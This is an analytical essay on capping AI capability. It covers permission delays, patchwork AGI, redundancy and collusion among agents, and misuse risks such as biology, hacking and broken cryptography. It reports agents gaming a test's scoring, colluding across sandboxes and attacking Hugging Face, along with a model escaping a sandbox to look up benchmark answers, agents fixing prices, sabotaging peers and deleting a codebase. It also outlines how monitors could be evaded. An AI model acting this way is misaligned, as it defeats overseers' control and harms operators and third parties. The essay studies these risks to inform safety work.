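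He then made some steps wait for authorisation. In the digital setting, this cut the speed advantage of a superintelligent agent with *β* = 0.9 over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. Waiting for approval limits the gain from intelligence, as slow trials did for the ten-year drug. If a project takes an ordinary agent 90 days and a superintelligent one 10, adding a 20-day wait to each cuts the advantage from 9 times to less than 4.

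Luuk concludes that governments and companies should give AI systems as few permissions as possible, keep dangerous knowledge away from them and require independent approval for critical actions. He worries most about digital systems, because an AI can run tests in them at computer speed. For the most dangerous digital actions, he would bring back physical delays, such as requiring a person to turn a key.

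### What the simulation leaves out

The tenfold ceiling comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If the ordinary agent's intelligence were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be a hundredfold. In his runs, the superintelligent agent outperformed a nearly random one by a factor of up to 82. Nobody knows which values of *β* would describe a person or a future AI, so we cannot use the simulation to estimate how much faster a real superintelligence would be.

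The agents also lack many of the abilities that people fear or hope for in a superintelligence. They choose from a fixed list of ideas and cannot invent the quicker experiments Amodei expects. They cannot trick the person who authorises a step, because the simulation treats authorisation only as a delay. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems, and that it leaves out competition between developers, new knowledge from reasoning alone and the way discoveries build on one another. The simulation does show that compulsory waiting shrinks a speed advantage if nobody can avoid the wait.

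Luuk accepts that lowering intelligence slowed progress substantially in every scenario, but he still considers it the wrong priority. He argues that if an AI improves very quickly, no operator can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on access and knowledge will also work. This is a good objection to weakening a system that is already running, but a much weaker one to a capability cap, which developers would apply before they built the system. His stronger objection is that a less intelligent system can still do great harm if people give it dangerous instructions and control over something important.

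### Could a smarter system get its own access?

Critics of Luuk's approach reply that a system that is intelligent enough would not stay within the limits people set. It could find a flaw in the software, persuade someone to give it a password or work out the missing knowledge for itself. Luuk counts hacking as a gain in control, not as a use of intelligence. This understates the importance of intelligence, because Bob's access to the bank account depends on how well he can hack.

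Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted Christiano's lectures, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Christiano thinks such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

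Luuk answers that fooling one person is not enough if a critical action needs two people's approval through separate channels. To exploit a software flaw, the AI would have to find it, get close enough to use it and act before the defenders respond. Whether it could do all this depends on how well people have built the particular system. This is a reasonable objection to the view that escape is automatic, but it also makes safety depend on careful work by every organisation that runs a powerful AI. In the Anthropic incidents, the models reached the internet without having to outwit anyone, because the company and its testing partner had failed to keep them off it.

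Limits on access therefore work best together with limits on capability, because a weaker AI is less able to get around access limits and needs fewer of them. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find and use, limits meant to control it are futile, and people's only protection is to give it goals that make it safe.

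## Do many limited systems add up to a superintelligence?

Limits on capability and access usually apply to one system at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of a system that stays within them. If the copies worked together well enough, they could form what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence.

A group can outperform its individual members partly by dividing the labour, so that each member does the part it does best. Companies of people already work this way, but AI systems have other advantages. Training each surgeon takes decades, whereas a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers can hold. The copies can work day and night, much faster than people. They can also share a memory, so that when one agent writes a discovery into a common database, a thousand others can use it seconds later.

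Adding more systems to a group helps only with work that several can do at once. Steps that must be done in order limit the gain, as slow trials do in developing a new drug.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that the first AGI may be a group of limited agents that have general ability when they work together, though none has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI* and cite Drexler's services model as a forerunner. They worry most about a patchwork that nobody planned, because a developer who builds one on purpose can at least add safeguards.

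Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. No agent could have analysed the company's finances alone.

By late 2026 one leading model could do all four jobs, so this example no longer shows that a group is necessary. But Tomašev and colleagues also argue that businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents and connect them, because the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Shared technical standards already let agents find and use one another's skills. The group might then develop general ability slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might even hire people for physical work while the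 agents set the goals.

Testing the members of a patchwork AGI one at a time would not reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. They would also track how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a permanent, tightly connected core. The range of subjects matters most, because a car factory also does things that none of its workers could do alone.

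They propose four layers of defence.

| Layer | Examples | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in a closed system with verified identities, charges for harmful behaviour and automatic halts | The system is useful only if it affects the outside world, and each channel that allows this is also a way out |
| Safety of each agent | Every agent has to resist manipulation and have a reliable off switch | Agents that are safe alone can do harm together |
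| Monitoring | Overseers watch for sudden jumps in a group's ability and trace the causes of accidents | Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm level |
| Regulation | Courts assign liability, insurers charge more for riskier agents and governments coordinate | Whoever captures the central controls can disable or misuse them |

The first layer includes a capability cap for groups. If a group's success rate jumped, or the group used too much of the available computing power, software would quarantine its agents and ration their resources. Tomašev and colleagues think a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate the dealings between agents but cannot easily see inside one mind. They accept that many of these measures do not exist yet, and they say the layers make a robust defence only if they mostly fail for different reasons.

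### Teams of agents in mathematics

The best evidence that a team of agents can complete a very large task comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat stated the theorem. Mathematicians then wanted a version that a computer could check step by step, and they expected it to take years to write.

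In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that it contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could find an unproved statement in the tree and start work without remembering the whole project.

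The agents also corrected one another. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. People occasionally told the agents what to work on first, but wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

Anthropic then tried a much larger team. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem again with no researcher steering them. Instead of Prove2Me, they had general-purpose tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run. But the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from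 the first proof, so nobody can tell how much of the speed came from the team's size.

Both teams finished far sooner than mathematicians had expected. But the job suited a group as few others do, because people had already discovered the main ideas, the work split naturally into thousands of pieces, and Lean rejected every faulty step.

### More work or better thought?

Sceptics reply that running more copies of a system increases the amount of work done without improving its quality. OpenAI got from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by training a new model, and ten copies of GPT-3 would not have matched GPT-4. Soares makes a similar point by comparing trained engineers with six-year-olds.

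Some simple arithmetic shows when numbers can make up for talent. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. If the problem is completely beyond the system, the chance is zero and more attempts don't help. Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. The proof checker Lean can do that for a formal proof, but no program can reliably pick the best of 500 business strategies.

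Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments consistent with this view. In one, 45 agents shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, and some agents built their own tools or specialised in one kind of flaw. But in the parts of the code that both the team and agents working alone had searched, the team found about as many flaws as the lone agents did for the same amount of computation. In another experiment, teams of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive.

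A group can even do much worse than one of its members would alone with all the group's facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. All four agents knew facts that favoured the wrong option, and each also held private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of people make the same mistake of relying on what everyone already knows.

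By contrast, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs will come from groups of AI systems that think differently, not from one superintelligent system. A varied group searches more widely, because one member may find a way forward where another gets stuck. It also keeps unpopular ideas alive for longer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, while a few dissenters kept working on the correct explanation, a bacterial infection. Some members can also take risks while others check the evidence, two habits that rarely go together in one mind.

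Developers can create this variety by adding randomness to the answers of identical models, instructing copies to reason from different perspectives, or using models with different designs and training data. Singer and Garzino Demo think the last method produces the most fundamental variety, because such models are least likely to share mistakes. Having a model criticise its own work is only a partial solution, since it has the same gaps in its knowledge when it criticises as when it writes.

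The evidence comes from mathematical models and the history of science, not from experiments on teams of AI systems. It suggests that variety helps researchers of roughly similar ability, but it does not show that any number of them could match a mind that surpasses people as people surpass chimpanzees. Groups of limited systems can therefore plausibly reach superintelligence in speed and output, at least on work that computers can check, but nobody has shown that they can reach it in quality of thought.

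### When five systems are safer than one

Variety also matters for safety. People often hope that if one AI system goes wrong, others will catch the error. Suppose five systems each fail 10% of the time.

If the five are monitors, and any one of them can block a dangerous action, a disaster happens only when all five fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000.

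Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's failures have a cause that makes all five fail at once, such as a gap in their shared training data. This happens 2% of the time. The other failures almost never coincide, so the chance of disaster is about 2%. That is 2,000 times as high as before, although each monitor is just as reliable.

The five systems might instead be agents controlling dangerous equipment, where one failure is enough to cause a disaster. The chance that none of them fails is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster.

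| What causes the disaster | Five systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| All fail, and a fifth of failures share a cause | About 2% | About 2% |
| Any one fails, independently | 41% | 65% |

Extra monitors do almost nothing about a shared cause, and extra agents with dangerous powers make things worse.

Real AI systems may have many of their failures in common. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the project. In another test, agents had to send jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still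 to behave much more alike than people do in the same situation.

A backup system also has to be strong enough to stop the one that fails. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, an undated blog post, models a group of AIs that try to shut down a member that has turned against people. If *M* of them join forces, their combined strength is the sum of their individual strengths divided by *M*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* measures how badly they cooperate. With perfect cooperation, *c* is 0 and four equal AIs are four times as strong as one. If *c* is 0.5, they are twice as strong, and if *c* is 1, no stronger than one.

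Under the post's assumptions, 200 AIs of similar ability keep the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or less with high confidence. Once their abilities drift far apart, the chance is still quite likely to be above 10% even with 200 AIs, because the strongest may overpower the rest. These numbers depend heavily on guesses about the AIs, but they are a reason to cap the most capable system as well as add more systems to watch it. The post also assumes that the AIs' abilities are independent and that the others do not secretly join the one that has gone wrong.

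### Keeping systems from colluding

Systems that share a fault may fail together by accident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes *collusion*, which is cooperation that people do not want, from conflict and failures to coordinate. A monitor that colludes with the agent it watches is worse than no monitor, because people rely on it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people could safely use several very capable systems without trusting any of them, as long as they prevented collusion. He thought this was feasible because collusion is fragile. His conditions resemble those that make it hard for companies to fix prices:

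- **Many participants.** A secret agreement is harder to keep when any of a large number of systems could break it.
- **Real differences.** Systems with different designs, training and knowledge are less likely to arrive at the same plan without discussing it.
- **Opposed roles.** One system proposes a plan, and others earn their scores by finding faults in it.
- **Restricted communication.** People control and inspect what the systems can send one another.
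- **No shared past.** Systems that do not remember earlier dealings cannot build up trust or return favours.

In an Anthropic experiment where most of these conditions were missing, three to eight agents sold the same goods over several rounds, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. None of them had to break its instructions to do this. For this reason, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that agents that each pass a safety test alone can still drift into collusion that no such test would reveal.

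This does not refute Drexler, because the sellers were few, had the same role and met repeatedly. But restricting communication is not enough if agents can coordinate by watching each other.

Copies of one model do not always cooperate, either. Anthropic told three copies to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and sabotaged one another's work. Mythos 5 copies eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with some older models ended by force or without a settlement. Agents that share a model reason alike, which leads them to cooperate when their instructions are compatible and fight when the instructions conflict.

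### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents colluded during a cybersecurity test, although each was in a separate *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should have kept it away from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

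The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary of the report that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that they were pursuing goals none of them could have achieved alone. The agents showed a modest collective ability, which they used against the people running the test.

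The separate sandboxes should have satisfied Drexler's condition on communication, but the isolation failed. The message board then gave the agents a shared memory, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. The agents also had the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat, and none had the job of exposing the others.

Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were already doing it. OpenAI cleared the message board once without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under another agent's direction, which may have made them too ready to go along with the group. Claude agents in a UK government test also coordinated across runs that were meant to be separate, so the problem is not confined to one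 company.

The incident is weaker evidence of how often ordinary agents would join such a group. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. An agent was also unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Roughly 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, so even closely related agents did not all behave alike.

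Still, a developer should not count 1,200 agents built on one base model as 1,200 independent safeguards. A situation that makes one agent misbehave may make hundreds misbehave, as in the second row of the redundancy table. Anderson adds that this can happen even if the agents have no lasting hidden goal, so evidence that a model has no such goal is not enough to show that a large group of its copies is safe. Developers would also have to test groups, which they rarely do before release.

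Training agents to resist one another's influence could help, but it has also caused problems. Anthropic trained some Claude models to stand up to hostile agents and to run a business, and those models lied and formed cartels in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one they use, ideally one from a different family. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a developer that wants an independent monitor may have to rent one from a competitor or accept a weaker one.

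## Which catastrophes are possible without superintelligence?

An AI system that works as intended can still cause a catastrophe if its user wants one. Critics therefore say that keeping AI below superintelligence only shifts the risk from loss of control to other dangers, especially *misuse*, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm.

A capability cap might lower the total risk while making misuse a larger part of it, or it might leave the total unchanged. It might also raise the total, because bounded systems would spread to far more people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without a cap, loss of control has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else has a 4% chance, and that a cap cuts the 10% to 2%. Adding the percentages is accurate enough for small risks.

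| | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Cap, other dangers unchanged | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Cap, other dangers triple | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Cap, other dangers quadruple | 2% | 16% | 18% |

In this example the cap makes the world safer unless it at least triples the other dangers. Those dangers would exist without a cap, because developers on their way to superintelligence also build systems that are good at biology or hacking. But a cap could keep the world at that stage for longer, without whatever protection a superintelligence might offer. It could also spread these systems more widely. Aguirre predicts in *Keep the Future Human* that companies facing a limit on computation would work on making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. More people can afford to run a small system, so wider spread is the most plausible way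 for a cap to raise the total risk.

### Engineered plagues and "savant" software

Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that specialised software is a nearer danger to civilisation than superintelligence. He calls a program a *savant* if it greatly outperforms people in only one or a few fields, as a pocket calculator does.

His argument separates the mind that makes a decision from the equipment that carries it out, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years because he had the Soviet security services, which he could not have done from exile in Switzerland. In the same way, a hostile superintelligence could use existing laboratories to make a plague. A hostile person with savant software could do so earlier, because a system that excels at everything has to include software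 that excels at biology, and that software would exist first.

Sotos considers biology the worst case because so many people understand it, and because software can pass scarce expertise on to more of them. Suppose *N* people could each end civilisation with probability *P* in any year, and they act independently. The chance of collapse reaches one half after

median survival time = ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.69 / (*N* × *P*)

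With 3,000 such people and a one-in-a-million chance each per year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos also counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could do it, the median would be 3.8 years.

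The superintelligence looks harmless here because it is counted as one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 capable biologists. Adding it would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13 if there were 3,000 capable biologists, but only from 3.8 years to 3 if there were 180,000. Superintelligence therefore makes little difference only when the risk from people is already very high.

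The annual risk that any one person destroys civilisation is probably lower than one in a million. If 180,000 people had each posed that risk since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a one in seven chance of lasting until the end of 2026. The estimate depends heavily on what an attack requires. If an attack cost $1 billion, Sotos finds that only 2,755 people and families could have paid for it in 2021, and civilisation's median survival time would rise to 251 years.

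Sotos's reasoning also implies that the better people get at preventing plagues, the more they gain from preventing a dangerous superintelligence, because a superintelligence adds little risk to a world that is nearly doomed anyway. He wanted to move resources from one problem to the other, but his formula is a better argument for working on both.

The argument is partly right. AI far below superintelligence can increase *N*, the number of people able to do something terrible, and the risk grows in proportion. Aguirre points out that someone who wants chemical weapons today has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to commit a serious crime. An AI system without safeguards would supply the expertise and would not need persuading. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI with the skills of a virologist would make a catastrophic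 attack easier for terrorists.

There is little public evidence that this has already happened. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. This precaution does not show that the model could have helped them.

If AI does make attacks easier, Sotos doubts that it will help defenders as much. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine. Unlike a weapon, a treatment has to be safe. Defenders also have to prepare for every possible disease, because an attacker needs only one.

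### Hacking and the Mythos release

The evidence on cyberattacks is much better. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) argues that some of AI's largest and earliest effects may come in this field, because hacking takes place entirely on computers.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Through Project Glasswing, these organisations received up to $100 million worth of use to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them.

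Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in a program and building an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to do something the program should not allow. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. Some people who saw no advance over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

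Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, which its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with other AI tools. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that if everyone had such a model, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

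AI-enabled cyberattacks do not require superintelligence. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thinks Mythos was probably not even AGI, and that AI does not have to be AGI to do harm. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the July attack by OpenAI's agents was within the abilities experts already expected of leading models. People have also begun to use AI for attacks deliberately. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, notes that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, but in 2026 described real ones, including partly autonomous attacks by states.

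In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), weaker encryption could threaten online banking, private messages, hospital records and critical infrastructure.

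The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and are keeping their methods secret. They say the public faces no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. ABC News reports that American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as the goal for the wider move.

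That leaves several years in which someone else could find the same weaknesses. Researchers at two companies made discoveries of this kind within months, so secrecy may not last long. The US National Security Agency says that foreign adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a method an attacker finds in 2029 could expose messages from 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even without an attack, conflicting warnings that week rattled financial markets.

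A cyberattack that ended civilisation is still hard to imagine. Sotos himself calls this risk debatable, because people managed well in 1995 without depending on the internet. But power stations, water supplies and payments now rely on it, so going back would be difficult, and a long failure of all three could kill a great many people.

### Power in a few hands

People in charge of a country or a large company may also misuse AI. Rulers have always needed many others to carry out their orders. Stalin's killings required officers, guards and informers, some of whom could refuse or warn the victims. With AI systems, rulers could have people watched and reported on without such cooperation.

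Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. They also describe a "strategic monopoly", in which AI rapidly gives one state weapons that overturn the nuclear balance and let it dominate its rivals. That might well require superintelligence, so a cap on AI capability would make it less likely. Surveillance requires much less, because existing systems can recognise faces and read millions of messages.

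Restricting powerful AI can concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who gets access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme because it gave a few major technology companies access to the model. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, points out that this creates an imbalance and urges India to modernise or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure.

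Publishing the models for anyone to use would correct the imbalance, but users could then remove the safeguards. Aguirre also doubts that publishing them would spread power very far, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He would prefer governments and non-profits to develop AI for the public, and public funds to own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. He also wants AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's. These measures would help against powerful companies, but they are weak protection against a government that uses AI on its own people.

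### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could lose control of their future without a coup or a power-seeking AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and changes in one institution can reinforce changes in another. For example, a company that replaces its workers can spend the savings on lobbying for laws that suit it. Each decision to replace people may look sensible to the person who makes it, because a business that insists on human managers may lose to competitors that don't.

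This could happen with AI that is merely cheaper than people at most kinds of work, so a cap just below superintelligence would do little to prevent it. A rule that keeps people in charge of important decisions would do more, even if the AI advising them were very capable. Aguirre expects that stopping short of AGI would save many jobs from complete replacement, but that large numbers of people would probably still lose their work over a period of years.

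So far the evidence is indirect. Companies are giving AI more of their work, but in Epoch's tests the best models still did worse than a good employee, and people still own the companies and vote in elections. A reader of the Foresight Institute's scenarios suggested that people who no longer earn wages could keep their influence by owning capital. That would help, but owners rely on the state to protect their property, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to do so.

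### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products that people and organisations then have to adopt. They think people will stay in control, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

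Narayanan and Kapoor recommend addressing catastrophic risks by building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control, which they argue would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

In 2026 AI advanced faster than many sceptics had expected. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with Narayanan's side but concedes that believers in superintelligence have often made better forecasts of what AI can do. In 2022, for instance, a group of forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams thinks the believers are right about the direction of change, and that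 the best sceptical arguments show only that it will be slower and less extreme than they expect.

In July 2026, Narayanan still defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that it will hold "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it. By November there was some evidence of such a break. Williams cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration.

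Slow adoption is also less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system, but a hacker can start using it at once. Defenders have to wait, as the 2031 goal for new encryption shows. But the main responses to the discoveries of 2026 were to repair software and replace old encryption, the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Building defences first

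Aguirre responds to the charge that bounded systems merely shift the risk. He calls their dangers "probably manageable" if people have the will and can coordinate. But he said this about AI at the level of early 2025. He also wants strong restrictions on what developers may release, but companies still publish capable models that anyone can download and modify. He admits that people could fail to manage the dangers, though he finds it hard to see how more powerful systems would help unless people put them in charge and hoped for the best.

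Mythos is a counterexample to that last point, because a more capable model helped organisations repair their software without being put in charge of anything. Supporters of *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, want to do this much more widely, by developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones. In biology, that could mean cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of new diseases. Clean air protects against many airborne germs at once, which partly answers Sotos's point that defenders have to prepare for everything.

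The Foresight Institute's d/acc scenario applies the idea to ordinary infrastructure. Small local power grids sell electricity in normal times and keep running on their own if the main grid fails, while local farms add to the food supply. One reader objected that storing several days' electricity in batteries is still far too expensive. In the scenario, rich communities will have good backup systems and poor ones will not.

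Computer security has the same problem. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that small organisations, local governments and free software maintainers may not get the best defensive tools or know how to use them. Attackers can search for the weakest of them. It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier writers that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, and nine that defenders do.

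Defenders also need time before attackers get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips and that companies protect their models from theft and block harmful requests. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from their models. If such controls work, a cap probably lowers the total risk and leaves misuse as a larger share of it. But if developers respond to a cap by publishing many small, capable models, the number of possible attackers could grow enough to cancel the benefit.

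### Disasters that leave survivors

Supporters of bounded systems can also argue that most disasters short of superintelligence would not be final. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence could deliberately hunt down survivors and stop them from rebuilding. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. A disease that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million alive. Sotos, however, counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

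A plague that left only scattered survivors would still be the worst disaster in history, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild an industrial society. The knowledge of how to cause such a plague might survive too. But if the plague and a takeover by superintelligence were equally likely, the chance of recovering from the plague would be a good reason to work harder on preventing the takeover.

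The argument does not apply to a dictatorship that can detect every opponent, or to people gradually losing their influence over the institutions that govern them. Everyone might survive these outcomes and still have no way to reverse them. Capping AI at its late-2026 level would not rule out either outcome, because AI can already do much of the surveillance such a dictatorship would need and a growing share of the work people do.

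## Can a limit on capability be defined, built and measured?

A capability cap is only useful if people can define the limit, build AI that stays below it and check that it does. In May 2026, researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), adopts Aguirre's three axes of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and describes ways to limit each.

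### Limiting autonomy, generality and intelligence

Developers can limit an agent's autonomy by confining it to a sandbox, giving it only the permissions its job requires and making it ask a person before it does anything hard to undo. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent with permission only to read the code and suggest changes could not have done this.

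These limits slow the work down. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps of one minute each. If a person needs five minutes to approve each step, the job takes 300 minutes instead of 50. If only five steps need approval, it takes 75 minutes, but somebody has to know in advance which steps are dangerous. Luuk would rely mainly on limits of this kind, but they can fail. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

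The simplest way to limit generality is to train a narrow system, which never learns other tasks. Developers of a general model can instead try to filter particular knowledge out of its training text, or use *machine unlearning* to suppress knowledge it already has. Filtering seems to last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after the main training did. The best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining.

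Both methods can also remove useful knowledge. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses cannot help a vaccine researcher work on them. Filtering is also expensive to test, because developers have to train a model before they can see the filter's effects. The filter has to find the dangerous passages in an enormous amount of text, in many languages.

People can limit intelligence by using a weaker model wherever it is good enough. Many users only want facts, summaries or ideas, and a weaker model costs less to run. However, its answers to difficult questions are worse, and somebody has to judge how difficult a question is before choosing the model. An attacker may also be able to split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces that a weak model can handle.

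Training a model to refuse harmful requests sacrifices less useful capability than removing its harmful abilities, but the model can still carry out those requests if someone gets around the refusals. In one competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

### Capping computation

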